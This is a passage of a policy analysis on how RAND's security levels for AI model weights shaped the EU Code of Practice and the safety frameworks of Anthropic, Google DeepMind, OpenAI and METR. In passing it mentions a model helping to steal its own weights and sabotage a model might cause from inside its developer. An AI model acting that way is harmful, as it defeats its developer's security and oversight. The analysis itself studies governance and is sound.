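AISI's own testing could help settle which models need which level. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A finding like this is a good reason to guard a model's weights more closely, but AISI cannot order companies to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute has no legal power even to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

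In January 2025, alongside the voluntary code, the UK government promised a law that would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". It said the law would build on the commitments that companies had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. A RAND level would suit such a law much better than it suits a code for the whole economy, because the law would cover so few companies.

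### The Seoul commitments and international bodies

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 would have given legislators little guidance on security. Leading developers promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for proprietary and unreleased weights. Several American companies had used the same words in a promise to the White House in July 2023, so the phrase did not come from RAND's 2024 report.

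The promise covers insiders, one of the two groups in RAND's OC3 class, but does not describe any outside attacker. It requires companies only to "invest", so a company could keep it by spending money on security that a competent gang would still breach. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks, and each was free to adopt a RAND level in its own.

The International AI Safety Report summarises the scientific evidence on advanced AI for governments and does not recommend particular policies, so neither the January 2025 edition nor the February 2026 edition could make SL3 a minimum. At most, the report can cite RAND's work as an example. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report while also leading the EU working group that put SL3 into the December 2024 draft. His role in both is a reason not to read the report's lack of a required level as a judgement against RAND's scale.

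National safety institutes also cooperate through a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UKPOL, a website that republishes government press releases. As the name suggests, its members concentrate on testing what models can do. Reuters reported that Britain planned to use the institutes' July 2026 meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models. Such work can help a government judge how dangerous a stolen model would be, but it doesn't cover how developers can prevent the theft.

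No national institute in Singapore, Japan or Canada is known to require a RAND level. Sotiropoulos cites the October 2024 guidelines of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on matters such as keeping an inventory of AI assets and controlling access. Those guidelines, like the British code, are arranged by stages such as development and deployment, so each country can easily borrow from the other. A scale of attackers fits that structure less easily, because the same attacker may strike at any stage.

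| Date | Text | Legal status | Kind of reference to RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | NCSC-led guidelines on secure AI development | Voluntary | None; earlier than RAND's final report |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Voluntary pledge by companies | None; mentions insiders but not attacker strength |
| January 2025 | British Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Voluntary | None; "proportionate protections" |
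| January 2025 | Implementation guide to the British code | Optional examples | None in its advice on weights |
| January 2025 and February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | Scientific assessment, not binding | No required level; a named example at most |
| From 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary specification | None in the British code on which it is based |
| January 2026 | British request for information on secure AI infrastructure | Request for information, not binding | None; "sophisticated attackers" is too vague to match a class |

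## What developers' frameworks said before the EU drafts named a level

The second draft of the EU Code made SL3 a minimum on 19 December 2024. By then, none of the three largest developers with a published safety framework had promised to meet a numbered RAND level, but two of them, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had drawn on RAND's work. The EU drafters could therefore have come across RAND's ideas in its report or in the companies' policies.

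The EU drafters had few policies to borrow from. Sixteen companies had promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but that November *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, counted three detailed policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR compared weight security only at those three companies. It also mentioned Magic, a smaller developer that had promised to test advanced coding models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them. By December 2025, an updated version of METR's report counted twelve companies with published policies.

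### Anthropic's attacker descriptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. At ASL-2, the level for its models at the time, Anthropic would defend model weights against "opportunistic attackers". At ASL-3, non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and states should be unable to do so "without significant expense". Anthropic counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but left out about ten groups with state-level resources or backing. It also sketched ASL-4, at which theft should be prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself.

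These steps resemble RAND's scale because Anthropic had developed the ASL-3 measures in consultation with researchers who were writing a RAND report, and it named Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav among them. The measures included central storage of the weights, access through managed interfaces instead of downloads, controls that require more than one person, and a red team with access to the code. All four are also in the SL3 benchmark that RAND published eight months later.

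Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the 2023 version on 15 October 2024, after RAND's final report. For ASL-3, Anthropic listed the attackers it would protect against: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but it also narrowed the promise, because the 2023 version had aimed to make theft expensive for states.

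Anthropic's list fits OC3 fairly well. RAND's classes depend on an operation's resources, so a state's mass phishing campaign can fall in a low class even though an intelligence agency runs it. Anthropic gave no figures for staff, time or money, so its description is less exact than RAND's. For example, a terrorist group with $5 million to spend is on Anthropic's list but exceeds RAND's $1 million ceiling for OC3.

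Anthropic's 2024 policy cited RAND's report as one of several pieces of guidance to align with "where appropriate", alongside the NSA's information sheet and general standards such as NIST 800-53. The final EU Code later used RAND in much the same way, as a named example. Anthropic based the policy's actual requirements on its own list of attackers.

Those requirements did not yet apply to any model in October 2024, when Anthropic held all its models to ASL-2. Anthropic required ASL-3 security only once a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk, which is the kind of competitive pressure a common minimum is meant to remove.

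### Google DeepMind's numbered levels

Google DeepMind was the first of the three to use RAND's level numbers. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) dates the framework's publication to 17 May 2024, 13 days before RAND's final report. Google DeepMind cited RAND's earlier working paper. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) sets out five levels of security for model weights and gives a rough RAND equivalent for all but the lowest.

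| Google DeepMind's level | Main protection | Stated RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Industry-standard controls, such as multifactor authentication | None given |
| 1 | Limited access to the most valuable models; development models kept apart from production models | Approximately L3 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, with exceptions for business need | Approximately L3 to L4 |
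| 3 | Access only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations | Approximately L4 |
| 4 | Weights generally out of reach of people; confidential computing | Approximately L5 |

Level 1 corresponds only loosely to RAND's SL3. Its description does not mention staff screening or a second independent layer of defence, both of which RAND's final report requires at SL3. Some of the gap may come from changes RAND made after the working paper. Google DeepMind also matched its measures to RAND's scale without stating whom each level should stop, and the framework has little on attackers beyond a reference to "well-funded adversaries" at level 4.

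The numbers committed Google DeepMind to little, because it had left the question of which models needed which level to future work. It aimed to have the framework in place by early 2025. If a model came close to a dangerous capability before suitable protection was ready, the company would pause the work or add other precautions, but outsiders could not tell which security level would count as suitable. Under the classification used for official texts, this is a named example with numbers attached, not a required level.

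### OpenAI's open-ended promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, does not refer to RAND. OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. If a model was about to reach "high" in any area, OpenAI would harden its security to prevent anyone from bypassing its safeguards by stealing the model. It based this trigger on the model's risk before safeguards, which is the right measure for theft because a thief can often remove them.

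OpenAI's framework did not specify a fixed class of attacker. In a worked example about a highly persuasive model, it said security should prevent theft by "relevant actors", which in that case would probably include foreign disinformation groups. This is partly reasonable, because different models attract different thieves. But OpenAI's own security team would assess whether the protection was enough, and the framework said only that such protection "might require" measures like restricting access to a few named people. A reader could not tell from the framework whether OpenAI was preparing for a lone hacker or an intelligence agency.

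| Date | Developer | Attackers described | Kind of reference to RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Opportunists at ASL-2; non-state attackers at ASL-3, with some protection against states | Names the forthcoming report as a basis for its measures; sets no RAND level |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | No fixed class | None |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | "Well-funded adversaries", at the top level only | Named example, with approximate RAND levels but no minimum |
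| October 2024 | Anthropic | A list close to OC3 | Named example; sets no RAND level |

All three companies have since issued newer versions.

### What official drafters took from developers

NIST's July 2024 draft borrowed openly from developers, citing four of their frameworks. The EU Code drafts credited industry only in general terms. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed "industry best practice" and the experience of model providers among its sources, along with research literature and international approaches. It also reported that the chairs had held workshops with providers. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave a similar list, and neither list linked a particular clause to a particular company.

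Accounts of the first draft emphasize different contributors. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) credits a consultation open to many kinds of stakeholder, which drew 427 submissions. Wolters Kluwer's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has been released* (2024) emphasizes contributions from model providers. On either account, developers could put their ideas to the drafters early. But the first draft named no security level, so these early contributions alone cannot explain the later choice of SL3.

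The Code most resembles industry practice in its structure of safety frameworks and risk tiers. The chairs gave the underlying formula in the second draft: if a model has capability X, the company puts mitigations Y in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published commitments of this form before drafting began.

The formula came partly from outside industry. In 2023 Anthropic credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR, and mentioned policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. Google DeepMind cited a British government paper on safety processes. Governments, non-profits and companies had been exchanging ideas for more than a year before the EU drafters began.

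The December draft made SL3 the minimum for every model with systemic risk, whatever it could do, whereas the companies' frameworks based a model's protection on its capabilities. This minimum went beyond the companies' existing commitments. Anthropic was still holding all its models to ASL-2, and Google DeepMind had not assigned levels to models at all.

A developer could still have recommended SL3 as the minimum. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt its safeguards and that it hoped its policy might inform regulators about best practices. As a company already preparing for ASL-3, it also had a commercial reason to want its competitors to bear similar costs. This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else proposed SL3 to the chairs.

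Developers' influence on the form of the requirement is easier to see. In October 2024, Anthropic made its ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused" so that it could adapt its safeguards as knowledge improved. The EU drafters made a similar change in March 2025, replacing the SL3 benchmark with an SL3 goal after model providers and others complained. No comparable record connects developers to the choice of SL3.

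### Where the SL3 wording came from

The drafters could have taken SL3 from RAND's report, a company framework or a comment on the first draft. The wording suggests that it came from RAND, because "SL3" and "benchmark" are RAND's own terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had used RAND's level numbers in its framework, and Google DeepMind had written "RAND L3", without the "S".

Some of the details support the same conclusion. The December draft called for 256-bit encryption and background checks, as RAND's SL3 benchmark does, but neither measure appears in the three companies' frameworks. This is only moderate evidence, since both measures are common practice and the published frameworks are summaries. The companies may have listed more measures in the workshops.

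Other details fit RAND less well. The drafters wrote of "non-state actors", which was Anthropic's dividing line, while RAND named the OC3 class after cybercrime syndicates and insiders. But the term is common in security policy, so the drafters need not have taken it from Anthropic. They also included confidential computing, which RAND had reserved for SL4 and Google DeepMind for its highest level. Anthropic had mentioned it only in its sketch of ASL-4, so the drafters followed none of the published texts on this point.

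The timing suggests that comments on the first draft prompted the chairs to add a level. RAND's report and all the frameworks were public before 14 November 2024, when the chairs published that draft without one. Five weeks later, they had chosen SL3. In between, they received feedback, including answers to their question about which cybersecurity standards should apply. A respondent could have recommended SL3 in answer to that question. The chairs' stated reason, the demand for more concrete measures, explains why they added a level but not why they chose SL3.

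Comparing the texts cannot show whether the EU drafters drew on RAND or on the companies, because the companies and RAND had worked together. A rule on managed interfaces copied from Anthropic's 2023 policy would look much like one copied from RAND, because Anthropic had consulted RAND's authors on its rule. The idea might even have started at a company, since RAND had interviewed many experts from frontier AI developers.

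Publication dates don't establish who had an idea first. RAND's SL3 benchmark, published in May 2024, included having at least 5 percent of staff on the security team. That October, Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Anthropic may have taken the figure from RAND, or RAND may have learned it from companies such as Anthropic.

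An unusual detail copied from a company's framework would be better evidence. If the drafters had written "RAND L3", or had excluded about ten non-state groups with state backing, they would almost certainly have been working from a company's text. A dated submission recommending SL3, or notes from a provider workshop, would be better still. Without such evidence, the label most likely came from RAND's report, which the chairs either consulted themselves or heard about from a respondent.

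## What changed in developers' frameworks after the EU drafts

Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both drawn on RAND's work before the EU drafts named SL3, but they then revised their frameworks in different directions. By September 2025 Google DeepMind's framework contained phrases from the final EU Code, and in April 2026 the company raised its security standard for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders it promised to stop in May 2025, and in February 2026 it turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

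### Tests of influence

A company may change its framework after an official text appears without changing it because of that text. Five questions help to tell the difference:

- Did the official text come first?
- Does the framework use wording peculiar to the official text, and not just RAND's?
- Does the company give the official text as a reason?
- Does the company promise a regulator something different from what it promises in its general framework?
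- Did companies use SL3 less after the final Code dropped it in July 2025?

A framework's wording is usually the best evidence of whether the EU drafts influenced it, because many things happened in these two years and timing alone can't show which of them caused a change. A stated reason would be stronger evidence, but its absence proves little, since few companies want to say that a regulator made them improve their security. SL3 offers the closest thing to an experiment, because the requirement appeared in December 2024 and disappeared less than seven months later. If it drove companies' choices, their use of SL3 should have risen and fallen with it.

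| Date and version | Earlier wording | New wording | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Less clear about what lies beyond ASL-3 | Specifies which capability thresholds need safeguards beyond ASL-3 | Clarification | Clearer |
| 14 May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | None beyond "minor revision" | Looser |
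| 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind 3.0 | SL2 for misuse; SL3 and SL4 for AI research | The same levels | Lessons from earlier versions; evolving best practice | No change in level |
| 24 February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | No training or deployment without the required safeguards | Separates Anthropic's own plans from advice to the industry | Some commitments make sense only if competitors match them | Looser |
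| 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | SL2 for misuse | "Security Level 2+" for misuse | Protection against non-state actors and insiders | Tighter |
| 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Security measures prevent theft of weights | They also prevent unauthorised modification | None | Tighter |

### Google DeepMind's levels while SL3 came and went

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, less than seven weeks after the EU draft that made SL3 a minimum. In 2024 the company had not specified which models needed which level, but version 2.0 recommended a level for each capability threshold. It considered SL2 enough for models that could give serious help with biological and similar weapons or with cyberattacks. It reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research.

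Google DeepMind's security levels don't fit the idea of EU influence, although the date does. The December draft would have required SL3 for every model with systemic risk, but Google DeepMind chose a lower level for some of the most dangerous ones. The Seoul commitments are a simpler explanation for the date, because companies that made them had promised to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February.

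Google DeepMind kept these levels in version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025. To justify them, it argued that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing a model as OC3 groups. But the person who steals a model need not be the one who uses it. A criminal syndicate with no interest in weapons could steal the weights and sell them or post them online. The company warned that a leak of such weights could be "highly damaging".

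It reasoned differently about cyberattacks. It accepted that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly helps attackers, but expected automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage. It therefore concluded that higher security was probably not justified, given the harm to innovation.

By then the final Code had been public for ten weeks. It required Signatories, including Google, to plan for attackers who closely match OC3. Recommending SL2 was hard to reconcile with that duty, although Google DeepMind added that its security might often exceed the levels it recommended.

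In versions 2.0, 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research. The company did not extend the recommendation to other thresholds while the EU drafts required SL3, and did not withdraw it when the final Code dropped that requirement.

### Phrases from the Code in version 3.0

The Code's influence is more visible in the framework's wording about procedure, where some phrases in version 3.0 are nearly identical to the July 2025 text by Samwald and colleagues.

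| Subject | Final EU Code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to reassess the framework | When there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's "adequacy", or the company's "adherence" to it, has suffered | The same three expressions, in the same order |
| When to reassess a model | When something undermines "the justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | When something undermines "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" |
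| Access to the weights | "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" |

Companies took part in drafting the Code, so Google could have supplied some of this language, but two details make it more likely that Google borrowed it from the Code. Google DeepMind generally writes about model "weights", while the Code uses "parameters". The company also promised to assess whether its framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", a term from the AI Act, though elsewhere it wrote of "severe" risk. In version 3.1 it replaced "systemic" with "significant and severe".

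Most of the shared wording is about when to reassess a framework or a model. The phrase about interfaces concerns security, but RAND had also recommended that type of measure, and the phrase does not commit the company to stopping any particular attacker.

The company's public explanation, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), didn't mention the Code. It attributed the new version to work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and evolving best practice. "Government" could include the AI Office, but it could just as easily refer to the British or American safety institutes.

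### Security Level 2+

Google DeepMind made its largest change to security in version 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It replaced SL2 with its own level, "Security Level 2+", for the thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It defined this level as SL2 plus extra measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors".

These two groups make up RAND's OC3 class, and Measure 6.1 of the Code requires every Security Goal to include them. The wording is somewhat closer to the Code's "non-state external threats" than to RAND's name for the class.

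Two of the measures that Google DeepMind gave as examples match the Code more closely than RAND's report. The first is checking training data for signs of tampering. The Code's appendix requires this, whereas RAND's report deliberately leaves out sabotage. The second is running background checks on staff with sensitive access. The Code's requirement has about the same scope, while RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for checks on all employees. Other examples, such as testing by teams that imitate well-resourced attackers and a response team on duty at all hours, are too common to be evidence of either source's influence.

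The company raised the security level for weapons-related models above SL2 but left its old argument for SL2 almost unchanged. It still argued that the people most likely to misuse these models were unlikely to pose a theft threat at OC3's level. If a new analysis of thieves had prompted the change, the company would probably have revised this passage. An outside requirement that applies regardless of the company's own analysis would explain why it raised the level but kept the old argument.

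The timing also fits, because version 3.1 appeared three and a half months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, when a company would have been checking its documents against the Code.

California's SB 53 also seems to have influenced Google DeepMind's framework. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote about preventing the theft of weights, and in version 3.1 it added "or unauthorized modification". SB 53, which took effect between the two versions, requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". This is the closest match to the new wording, since RAND's report is about theft and Commitment 6 of the Code lists unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. Google DeepMind also added Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 to the documents it cited as part of the wider debate.

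Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ falls short of RAND's SL3. RAND's goal for SL3 is defences that would probably stop OC3 attackers, while Google DeepMind says only that its extra measures are meant to address the risk from them. Google DeepMind treats SL3 as a separate, higher level, with further measures to prevent any one person from reaching the weights on their own, harden infrastructure and stop data from leaving. There is a similar gap between the final Code and SL3.

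Google DeepMind also left itself a way to use less security than it recommends. It can accept a model's risk if the weights have the recommended protection or if it "otherwise" judges the protection adequate, such as when it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If competitors protected such models only at SL1, the company could cite that as grounds for doing the same. Version 3.0 introduced the two conditions for accepting risk with "for example", which left room for others. Version 3.1 tightened the policy slightly by removing those words.

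*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, called the higher standard an improvement but noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. That criticism applies to the clause on adequate protection, because the company decides which other models count as similar.

### Anthropic's narrower promises

Anthropic's first important change went against the EU draft then under discussion. In October 2024, it had excluded only insiders working for a highly sophisticated state from the threats ASL-3 was meant to protect against. Version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May 2025, excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", so Anthropic no longer promised protection against a skilled employee acting alone or one recruited by a less capable state.

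Anthropic called this a minor revision. It changed only a footnote, but insiders are half of the OC3 class. The new exclusion moved the list of attackers further from OC3, which the October 2024 version had matched fairly closely. Two months before the revision, the third draft of the Code had required protection against insiders at the SL3 goal, with no exception for sophisticated ones.

Model capability explains this change better than regulation does. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Until then, the standard had described future protection. Once it applied to a product, Anthropic would have breached its own policy if the standard covered any attacker the company couldn't yet stop. Narrowing the standard was a quick way to avoid a breach, but it gave outsiders reason to doubt how firm the remaining promises were.

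Anthropic signed the final Code, which counts senior researchers and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company as insider threats. Some of these people would surely be sophisticated, so Anthropic's Security Goal for the AI Office had to cover people whom ASL-3 excluded. If Anthropic wrote a broader goal, that would be direct evidence that the Code made it promise more than it chose to promise the public. If it copied the ASL-3 exclusions, the AI Office could object that the goal left out insiders the Code covers.

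Outsiders usually can't make this comparison, because companies need not publish their Model Reports in full.

#### Version 3.0 and competitors

Anthropic changed the basis of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, which it announced on 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, it had still summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's central argument that some of the old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that stops alone will fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would itself be bad for safety. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of the measures affected.

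The policy now presents recommendations for the whole industry before Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic also cited RAND's judgement that strong protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would need help from the national security community. RAND had meant this as a reason for governments and companies to start work on SL5, but Anthropic used it as a reason not to promise such protection alone.

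The argument from competition has some force, because protecting one company's weights against an intelligence agency does less good if the agency can steal a similar model from another company. The argument is weaker when a company is clearly ahead, because its model is then the one worth stealing. Accepting the argument also gives developers a reason to wait, since none has to move first if each makes its security conditional on the others'.

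A common legal minimum, such as the SL4 duty in the March 2025 draft of the Code, would address this problem, but the final Code sets no minimum for protection against state attackers. Anthropic gave slow government action on AI safety as one reason for version 3.0 of its policy, so the lack of strong rules may have affected that policy more than the existing rules did.

Anthropic has since revised the new policy several times, including version 3.1 on 2 April 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.4 keeps the order of version 3.0, with advice to the industry first and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

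### First frameworks and revisions at other companies

Several companies published their first frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025. Microsoft promised to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. These match the two groups of attackers in OC3, though Microsoft set no RAND level. In a draft, xAI aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous category of model against hacking as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

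All three documents came after the December draft, but only xAI's wording closely resembles it. xAI's phrase is a shorter version of the draft's "highly motivated, well-resourced non-state actors". The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic had used "non-state" since 2023 and "motivated" is an ordinary word for attackers. Microsoft's approach is consistent with its request that same month for the EU to specify outcomes instead of lists of measures. Although Microsoft objected to the draft, its framework names the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

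Meta's wording is the loosest of the three because it lets cost limit the protection. A company could satisfy it with defences that a competent gang would breach, if better ones were commercially impractical. Meta later refused to sign the Code, so it never had to reconcile this wording with a Security Goal.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a month after the third EU draft. The revised framework required security controls for models that reached its "high" threshold but did not tie them to a RAND level. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have similar clauses, so some safeguards at all three leading developers depend on what other developers do.

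In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published policies. The list includes Amazon but not Mistral, though both are Signatories. A company can follow the Code without being on the list, because its duty is to give its framework to the AI Office. The Code may therefore have led companies to write some frameworks that the public has never seen.

### METR's example framework

The drafts' influence is clearer in METR's templates for developers, which METR openly based on successive texts of the Code. It wrote them from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer and put them in the public domain so that companies could copy and adapt them. In the first edition of the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third EU draft, the hypothetical developer promised to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal". It would pursue SL4 if it reasonably foresaw attacks from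 OC4 groups, as the EU draft required.

METR issued a new edition on 13 August 2025, five weeks after the final Code appeared, and another on 18 November.

| Subject | Based on the third draft | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General minimum | At least the SL3 goal | The Code's objectives "and/or" best practices such as SL3 and SL4 | At least SL3 measures |
| Models that can carry out cyberattacks | SL3 goal | SL3 goal | SL3 goal, with SL4 for a new higher tier |
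| Models that help with chemical or biological weapons | SL3 | SL3 | SL3, confirmed by independent assurance |
| Models weaker than a freely downloadable one | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Outside security review | Regular | If internal expertise is inadequate | Expected, without that condition |

In August, METR removed the general promise of SL3 and instead listed SL3 as one of several examples of good practice. It also adopted the Code's exemption for weaker models and its condition on outside reviews. For models that automate AI research, it lowered the security level from SL4 or above to SL3 or above. METR said it aimed to follow the Code, so the Code is a documented cause of these changes.

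METR still kept SL3 in its August template for the example risk tiers on cyberattacks, weapons and AI research, but noted that the Code did not prescribe those tiers. The template was therefore closer to real companies' frameworks, which tie a security level to a capability, than to the earlier EU drafts, which tied SL3 to every model with systemic risk.

In November METR restored SL3 as the general minimum in its template, although the Code hadn't changed. METR had started to draw on SB 53 as well, and quoted its requirement that developers describe how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It also pointed out that the Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Neither text requires SL3, so METR apparently regarded it as good practice in its own right. METR had reduced the template's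 use of SL3 when the EU dropped the level, and reversed that change within about three months.

The November template requires SL4 protection before development begins on any model that can solve half of the hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. METR also lists as a limitation that measures for SL4 and above "have not yet been developed", so a company that took both statements literally could not start work on such a model. Anthropic faced much the same problem with its own policy and changed the commitment.

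The template shows how a careful reader turned the Code into a framework, but it does not bind any company. METR warned in November that it did not consider the template state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

### Changelogs and Measure 1.3

Measure 1.3 of the Code could make such comparisons much easier. With each update to its framework, a Signatory must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and the date. It must also assess the framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework, or its own compliance with it, is no longer good enough. In the assessment, it must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them.

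The valuable part of the changelog is the explanation of why the framework changed. Readers can see how a policy changed by comparing two versions, but only the company knows whether it raised a level because of a law, a new model, a customer or a break-in. However, the duty to include a changelog covers the framework that the AI Office receives, and the company can leave the changelog out of any public summary.

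In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind listed only the earlier versions and their dates. In version 3.1, it listed six changes, one of which raised its security standard to Security Level 2+ "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". The company did not say why SL2 had been enough in September but no longer was in April, such as whether a duty under the Code required the change or a model had reached a threshold.

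The move from a list of dates to a changelog may be an effect of Measure 1.3, but SB 53 is an equally plausible cause, since it requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind also replaced its commitment to update the framework at least once a year with a commitment to review it that often. This is looser, because a review can end without any change, but it matches the Code, which requires an annual assessment and updates only "as appropriate". The company did not list this change in its changelog.

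The Code doesn't explain Anthropic's openness about changes to its framework. Anthropic was keeping a changelog before the final Code existed. It called the change in version 2.2 minor, but the entry lists exactly which insiders the standard no longer covered, so readers could see that it had become looser. The reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0 are also much fuller than Measure 1.3 would demand.

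### Rival explanations

RAND's report alone can explain why companies use its security level numbers. Google DeepMind was already using them in May 2024, and later versions of its framework refer readers directly to RAND. The report does less to explain Security Level 2+, which is not a RAND level. A company that wanted only to follow RAND more closely would have moved from SL2 to SL3.

A stronger rival explanation is that models were reaching dangerous thresholds. METR noted that by August 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all treated their models as possibly able to help non-experts with biological weapons, and had added safeguards. This gave Google a reason to reconsider SL2, which now applied to a real product. But Google DeepMind kept SL2 in the version of its framework published that September. Because the threshold was already close that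 summer, it doesn't explain why the company waited until the following April to change it.

Companies also copy one another. Google DeepMind referred to Anthropic's framework for SB 53, which shows that it followed its competitor's documents, and both companies argue that the strongest security works only if the whole field adopts it. Google DeepMind had attached this argument to its SL4 recommendation by September 2025, five months before Anthropic built its new policy around a similar one. But imitation can't explain Security Level 2+, because Anthropic had loosened its own standard on insiders the year before.

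Government customers may have influenced these changes more than is clear from the published texts. The security framework that Congress ordered for the Defense Department's AI purchases covers insiders and tampering, and Google DeepMind strengthened its wording on both a few months later. A company that sells to the military would have had a commercial reason to do this even without the EU. But a military buyer can put its requirements in a contract and inspect the results, so the company wouldn't need to change a public framework to satisfy it.

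The Code is the best-supported explanation for Security Level 2+ because it accounts for the two groups of attackers, the check on training data, the scope of the background checks and the unchanged reasoning. SB 53 better explains the added words about modification. An approaching threshold and worry about competitors explain Anthropic's changes more convincingly than any official text does.

### Changed wording and changed security

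A stricter framework does not prove that anyone's weights became harder to steal. Google DeepMind lists background checks on people with sensitive access among the extra measures that may form part of Security Level 2+. In a separate passage on misuse by its own staff, the company describes background checks and access restrictions as "baseline controls" that it already has. At least part of the new level may therefore be existing practice under a new name.

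A developer can also narrow its security commitments without weakening its defences. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, it did not have to remove any controls from its servers, and its defences could have improved that month. The new wording reduced what outsiders could hold the company to, which matters most if its defences later weaken or fail.

Better evidence would come from having an outside team, with several months and a budget of €1 million, try to copy the weights before and after a company adopts a new standard. A company could also publish how many people can reach the weights directly, and how that number changed. Google DeepMind reports that Google subjects its infrastructure to penetration tests and improves it in response, but does not give the results. Anthropic has published sabotage risk reports on its most capable models, but these cover harm that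 a model might cause from inside the company and do not show how well the company would withstand a criminal syndicate.

The AI Office can judge better than the public whether Security Level 2+ was only a change of label, because it receives the Model Reports. It was only a change of label if Google's reports from late 2025 and mid-2026 list the same controls. If the later report adds controls, Google did more than rewrite its framework, and its confidential changelog should give the reason.
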